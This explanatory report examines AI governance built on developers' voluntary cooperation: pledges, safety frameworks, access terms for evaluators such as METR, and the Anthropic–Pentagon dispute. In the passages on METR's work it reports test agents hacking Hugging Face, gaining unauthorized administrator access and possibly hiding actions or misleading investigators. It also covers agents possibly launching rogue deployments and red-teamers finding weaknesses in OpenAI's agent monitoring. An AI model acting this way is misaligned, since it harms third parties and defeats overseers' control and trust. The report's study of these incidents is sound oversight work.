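# AI governance that depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, and how that cooperation breaks down

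## What voluntary cooperation with AI developers consists of

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Governments and independent researchers want to examine these models before they are released to the public, because a model that writes good software may also help someone break into a hospital's network, and one with knowledge of biology may help someone make a pathogen. In the United States and Britain, outsiders who examine models mostly depend on the developer's permission. Permission-based governance is oversight that works only while the company being overseen agrees to it. The alternative is a right of access, a legal power to examine a model or a company's records whether or not the company agrees.

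AI developers cooperate voluntarily in four ways. They sign public pledges, write their own safety policies, give government testers access to their models, and give private evaluators access to models or records. The largest developers do all four.

### Public pledges

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no law requires and no authority can enforce as such. The White House announced the first prominent set on 21 July 2023. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

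The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises by AI developers. Signatories would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming). They would share information about risks with governments and with one another, guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, and prioritize research on harms such as bias. Finally, they would build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change, a promise they seem unlikely to break.

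The commitments left much to the companies' discretion. Where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, so it excludes GPT-4 and Claude 2. The red-teaming promise lists dangers to consider, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but it sets no passing standard and does not specify what a company must do after a bad result. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, noted that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Signatories have since kept these promises very unevenly.

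Ten months later, the British and South Korean governments secured more demanding commitments at a summit they hosted in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had sixteen initial signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could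 bring the risk back under the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The commitment is strongly worded, but the company sets its own risk threshold, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk stays below it. It also decides which details are too commercially sensitive to publish. Its approach "may evolve", as long as it explains the change publicly.

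The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. On paper this improves on the 2023 structure, because it gives an outside party a permanent role. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it has no penalties. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) points out that it also leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards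 they apply. Reporters had noticed the same gap in July 2023.

### Company safety frameworks

A company safety framework is a developer's own written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The first appeared in September 2023, before developers at the Seoul summit promised to write them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

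OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a fair example of a voluntary safety policy. It covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two risk levels, "High" and "Critical". In the biological category, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then withholds the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards must then also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

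METR compared the twelve documents and found that nine contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve include provisions for updating the policy. Six Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had not published a framework when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed them.

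### Access for governments and private evaluators

Companies write pledges and frameworks about themselves, whereas an access agreement lets an outside body examine a developer's models or records on stated terms. The most valuable agreements allow pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its release.

Two government bodies do most of this work in the English-speaking world. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The American center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according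 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In May 2026 CAISI, a centre within NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that government evaluators can test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can test capabilities the safeguards might block. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so all five of the big American laboratories were now taking part, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the centre had no permanent legal standing. The arrangement therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies, which can stop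 supplying models, and of the administration, which can reshape the centre.

The terms of government testing are not always public either. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. The government invites laboratories to take part but does not compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had not released the document or the metrics when Wang (2026) reported on the framework in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

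Private evaluators depend on the developers even more directly. The main one is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about their risks. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. METR said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had piloted informal procedures with developers but did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments from them.

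A more recent example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot involving several companies. METR acknowledges in the report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the exercise. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option", which let them leave without public notice.

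### Why governments took this route

In 2023 there was a good case for relying on voluntary pledges, because legislation is slow and the models were changing every few months. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) predicted that binding rules would take time and that the pledges would give "some measure of accountability" until then. Congress had not written a statute to govern these models, so pledges were probably the only realistic option that summer.

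Expertise was also scarce. Most of the people who knew how to test frontier models worked for the companies that built them, and the 2023 commitments describe safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Legislatures can hardly require tests that nobody has designed yet. Wildeford adds in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a voluntary trial produces evidence about which rules are workable. He cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations and formal regulations grew out of those standards.

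Another reason was that many countries worried strict rules would send business to places with looser ones, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

All of these arguments support voluntary cooperation as an interim measure, and the governments of the time presented them that way. The Biden White House called its pledges a "bridge to government action". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but thought other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. In the more tentative wording of the 2026 accord, "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into law. The argument that government lacks expertise, at least, has since weakened. The staff of a testing centre that has completed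 40 evaluations, even on $10 million a year, know far more than anyone in government did in 2023.

### Where a promise ends and a duty begins

A contract is one of three stronger instruments that are easy to confuse with a voluntary commitment. It binds because two parties have exchanged promises, and either party can sue if the other breaches it, though the general public usually cannot. An access agreement may well be a contract, but it could either require the developer to hand over its next model or only set the terms for models the developer chooses to hand over.

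A licence condition makes permission to operate depend on good conduct. Medicines are regulated this way, with regulators making the final decision on whether a drug goes on sale. ITPro reported that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew this contrast with AI when they called for powers to compel access to AI models. A statutory duty applies to every company within its scope, including those that never agreed to it, and it does not lapse when a chief executive changes their mind.

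The line between voluntary and legally binding commitments is less clear than these definitions suggest. Suppose a developer publishes a safety policy promising not to release any model past a certain threshold without certain safeguards. It sells subscriptions to businesses, some of which read the policy, and then releases such a model without the safeguards and without disclosing this. No law required the policy, but American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, has long pursued companies that broke their own published privacy policies, and it might also treat the safety policy as a representation to customers.

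The case would be difficult. The agency would have to show that the policy was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. That is plausible for a hospital that bought the model for clinical work, but much less so for someone with a free account who had never heard of the policy. The company would also have a decent defense if the policy was full of phrases like "may evolve". And the theory works far better against a company that secretly breaks its policy than against one that openly rewrites it before releasing the model.

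Negligence law also makes the distinction between voluntary and mandatory practices less clear. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do, so, as Wildeford explains, a safety practice that begins as a pledge can become part of the standard in a lawsuit. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

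### Four questions, four pressures

To judge how strong an arrangement is, it helps more to know who can end it, how much notice they must give, what they would lose by ending it, and who would find out than to know what it is called.

A company can withdraw from a pledge on its own and for any reason. Either party to an access agreement can end it or ask for new terms, and CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments must explain publicly when their approach changes, but the text sets no notice period, and the 2023 commitments contain no procedure for leaving.

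Leaving a voluntary arrangement mostly harms a developer's reputation, so the consequences are hard to estimate. Wildeford thinks that backsliding can bring public anger and government action if people are paying attention, but that otherwise a company may face no repercussions. A developer that leaves a government testing programme might also lose benefits such as evaluations that draw on classified knowledge.

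The question of who would notice if a developer stopped cooperating gets the least attention and may matter most. Anyone can compare two versions of a published framework, but it is harder for outsiders to see whether a developer still gives evaluators access to its models. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on. This precaution is sensible, and companies would probably share less without it, but it also means that a developer could withdraw and few people would know. In Britain, four developers agreed in 2023 to open their models to testing before release. The public learned from a Politico story the following April that three of them had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

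Four pressures push companies and governments to end voluntary cooperation. In a political conflict with a developer, or over a predecessor's policies, a government can use the cooperation as leverage or let it lapse. Under commercial pressure, a developer may lose customers and time to rivals if it keeps an expensive promise that they do not. Corporate restructuring can move decisions to a new entity, or to new shareholders, who never made the promise. When leaders or staff change, the few people who negotiated an arrangement and believed in it are replaced by successors who may see it only as paperwork.

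## How the terms of access shape what outside evaluators can report

Relying on a company's permission affects oversight even while the company is cooperating. An inspector with a right of access can usually choose when to come and what to examine, and the company cannot block the report by refusing consent. An evaluator who has only permission must agree on timing, scope and publication with the company in advance, and both sides know that the company can invite someone else next time, or nobody. This negotiation shapes the findings before the public reads them. Three investigations that METR took part in during 2026 show this unusually clearly, because the investigators published their terms along with their results.

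### From invitation to publication

The developer decides whether an outside evaluation happens. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that METR seemed to have had no pre-release access since then, though many people in AI safety assumed it had. Outsiders can't easily spot such a gap because METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with laboratories as well as the information they share.

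Once invited, the evaluator negotiates which models, dates and questions it may examine. The developer then supplies the material, which limits what anyone can conclude. According to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC would have needed to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning (extra training that can bring out hidden abilities) to reliably judge the launched model's dangerous capabilities.

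Once the evaluator has drafted a report, the developer reviews it and asks for some information to be removed before publication. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said that METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about METR's interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone, and thought the review reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". This is a fair defence of the GPT-5 report, but it suggests that formal oversight would need different rules.

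Some contracts also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story from October 2026 in The Indian Express. But a detail the developer regards as a trade secret may also be important evidence of how risky its model is.

### A pilot with four companies

Some of these terms were better for METR's Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

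METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but that these would not hold up well against security and monitoring. This conclusion is unflattering to the companies, which counts in favour of the process.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report. Each received a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit reports for review and approval.

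The silent exit option reduced that gain. A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, so it could read METR's private report about it before deciding. All four named companies stayed, but the public report would have looked the same if a fifth had joined, disliked its private report and left. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the option remains, the published results could come to describe mostly companies that were content with what METR found.

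Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. The report omits several interesting details that supported its main claims without telling the reader. Its opening statement that no important information is missing, with noted exceptions, therefore rests only on METR's judgement of what was important.

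METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected smaller decisions as well as the design of the pilot. It set "a relatively high bar" for the redactions it would contest. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

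Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. The reluctance to compare companies probably harmed the public more. A government deciding where to send its inspectors, or a hospital choosing a supplier, would want to know which of the four companies had the worst safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. As one reader pointed out in a comment under METR's summary, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

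### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms of their access at length.

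The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI was not obliged to do this, and the report would have been considerably weaker without the extra visits and transcripts.

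OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure that continued after 13 July, both of which the company had described publicly. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to a key piece of internal software that day. The investigators could not confirm this because checking it was also out of scope. The end date is better supported, since Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both indicate that the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems then.

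METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six were close to ones METR had proposed in a post the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a reasonable question, but a "yes" would shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

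The agreement left out much of what an official inquiry would look into. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose during training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues list these exclusions openly, but a reader who sees only a headline about an "independent investigation" could easily mistake the report for a general verdict on OpenAI.

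OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They marked each paraphrase, but outsiders cannot check the paraphrases against the originals, and exact wording matters for judging what an agent was trying to do. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

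As usual, METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models through the company's programming interface (API). The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used the credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

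The credits themselves seem a minor threat to independence. METR's *Updates* reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could have paid for them itself. But OpenAI also gave the investigators help that was not for sale, and that even a richer evaluator would have had to ask for. It raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (chunks of text) a minute, and gave them a version of the model without the cybersecurity filters that had at first hindered their work.

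Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. This awareness influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

The evaluators' worry was sensible. If the first company to give outsiders access after a serious incident regrets it, the second may refuse, and the public will learn less. But as long as access remains optional, evaluators will have the same reason to be gentle in every later investigation, and readers cannot tell which sentences they softened.

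### The missing evidence at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic went deeper, but the public can check less of it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys, and measures of how much code its staff and agents produced. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes METR's list of this material in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

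METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

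METR's full report to Anthropic ran to about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so readers got a summary instead. METR's overall conclusions depended on redacted material, but it could publish them freely and disclose that dependence. In its redaction statement, republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR adds that it could not even describe some redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to remove, and acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

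Some of the findings are easier to check than others. The public report includes Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also reported seeing no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. That finding is more informative about future danger, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR was also not confident in the finding, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

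Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, gave a fuller defence, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

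The safety argument for the redactions is good, because publishing instructions for producing runaway acceleration could help cause what the report warned about. But outsiders cannot tell which redactions served safety and which served the business of Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. The safety argument also applies only to publication, not to sharing the evidence with a government official bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

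### Whether invited evaluators are independent

Critics doubt the independence of outside evaluations mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI choose the evaluators. Their doubts grew in the autumn of 2026. That September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But as recently as 5 October, both companies were privately negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a story in The Indian Express.

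The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved a right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it was following its usual practice of redacting confidential information and was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reported that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation.

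Anthropic announced better terms for METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees would get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They would not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted information.

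Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. Even if both sides are honest, a reviewer hoping for more access has a reason to be agreeable.

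The November assessment does not show how the new terms work in practice. McCandlish described it as separate from the new arrangement for evaluators inside the company, and Anthropic could redact anything in the assessment that was not public.

METR defends accepting such terms by arguing that the access was unusually deep and that each engagement sets a precedent. It said the four-company pilot involved more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations, and it called the OpenAI investigation an excellent precedent and the data from Anthropic unprecedented. The access did reveal information that the public could not have learned otherwise. For example, according to Infobae, Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

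Deeper access does not guarantee an evaluator's independence, however, and may even reduce it. An evaluator who sees only a finished model learns few secrets and can publish nearly everything, while one who spends 11 weeks with a company's training data learns many secrets, most of which the company will want to keep. Of the three engagements, the one with the deepest access also had by far the heaviest redactions, though three are too few to establish a rule. Precedent may embarrass a company that offers worse terms next year, but it does not prevent the company from doing so.

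### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports is the best evidence that an invited evaluator can still be blunt. In those reports, Anthropic argues that the dangers from its models are low. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR, unlike ordinary readers, could judge the redactions as well as the argument.

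METR did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. In the full review, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to indicate where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know that somebody outside the company has compared the redacted and unredacted versions.

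The reviews became more critical in May 2026, when METR examined Anthropic's report on the risks from automating AI research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

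The terms of access limited even this review. Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it summarized but did not publish. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had seen some of this evidence through other collaborations, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

In November, after comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and looking at other non-public data, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. Cotra went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

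METR did not lose its access over any of this. Anthropic opened its internal data to METR three months after the critical review in May, and in October it gave METR's staff desks in its offices. OpenAI also kept working with the organizations that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. The fear of losing future invitations may therefore be somewhat exaggerated, at least for an evaluator as prominent as METR, because people would notice if a company dropped it.

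A smaller evaluator would have less protection, and so would the company employees any evaluator relies on for candid answers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that same month in a dispute that involved communications with METR. The critical reviews also all concern a single developer, perhaps the one most eager to invite them. METR's list of publications includes no comparable review of a risk report by Google, Meta or xAI.

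## Political conflict between a developer and its government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Political conflict ends voluntary cooperation when a dispute about one matter spreads to the rest of the relationship. A government negotiating a military contract with an AI company is usually also the company's customer in other departments, its regulator and its partner in safety testing. If the two cannot agree on the contract, the government could buy from someone else and leave its other dealings with the company alone, but it also has many ways to punish the company for refusing. The best documented case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, formally the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

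### From a contract to a government-wide ban

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on poor terms. In 2025 Amodei opposed Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, and Anthropic lobbied against a bill to stop states from regulating AI. By September the two sides were also in conflict over how Anthropic's usage policy affected surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In October David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering".

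Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

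That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

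On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers that might expose government systems to sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since an army should not requisition software from a supplier it suspects of exposing it to sabotage.

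Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence.

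Within weeks, a disagreement over two clauses in a defence contract threatened Anthropic's whole business. The ban spread to agencies that had no part in the dispute. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage finance, ended all use of Anthropic's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model. A venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. dropped a planned investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

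### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth formalized his announcement in early March with two designations, each under a different law. The use of two laws explains why Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another.

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010 and protects sensitive military systems against sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors in a federal trial court in California. It challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

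The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March against all three measures before her. She delayed it for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency appeal. In her opinion, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" against Anthropic for bringing public scrutiny to the government's position. She thought Anthropic was likely to win on all three legal theories she considered, which Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* lists as retaliation, denial of due process and breach of the law on agency action. But the injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

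Two weeks later Anthropic lost in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit's April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) left the section 4713 designation in force while the case continued. The three judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but they noted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and some evidence that the refusal had been good for business. They weighed that loss against the burden of making the military keep "an unwanted vendor" while the United States was at war with Iran.

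In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin examined the government's evidence at length. The government's entire official justification was a four-page memo by Michael, although the Pentagon's rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the memo on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

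Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without giving it a chance to respond, and had stretched a law about covert sabotage to cover an open argument over contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and ruled for several agencies, including Commerce and NASA, on one claim because the evidence did not show that they had made final decisions.

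Within days of Anthropic's court win, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling did not affect the case there because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The judges agreed, and on 25 September they upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in an opinion also titled *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

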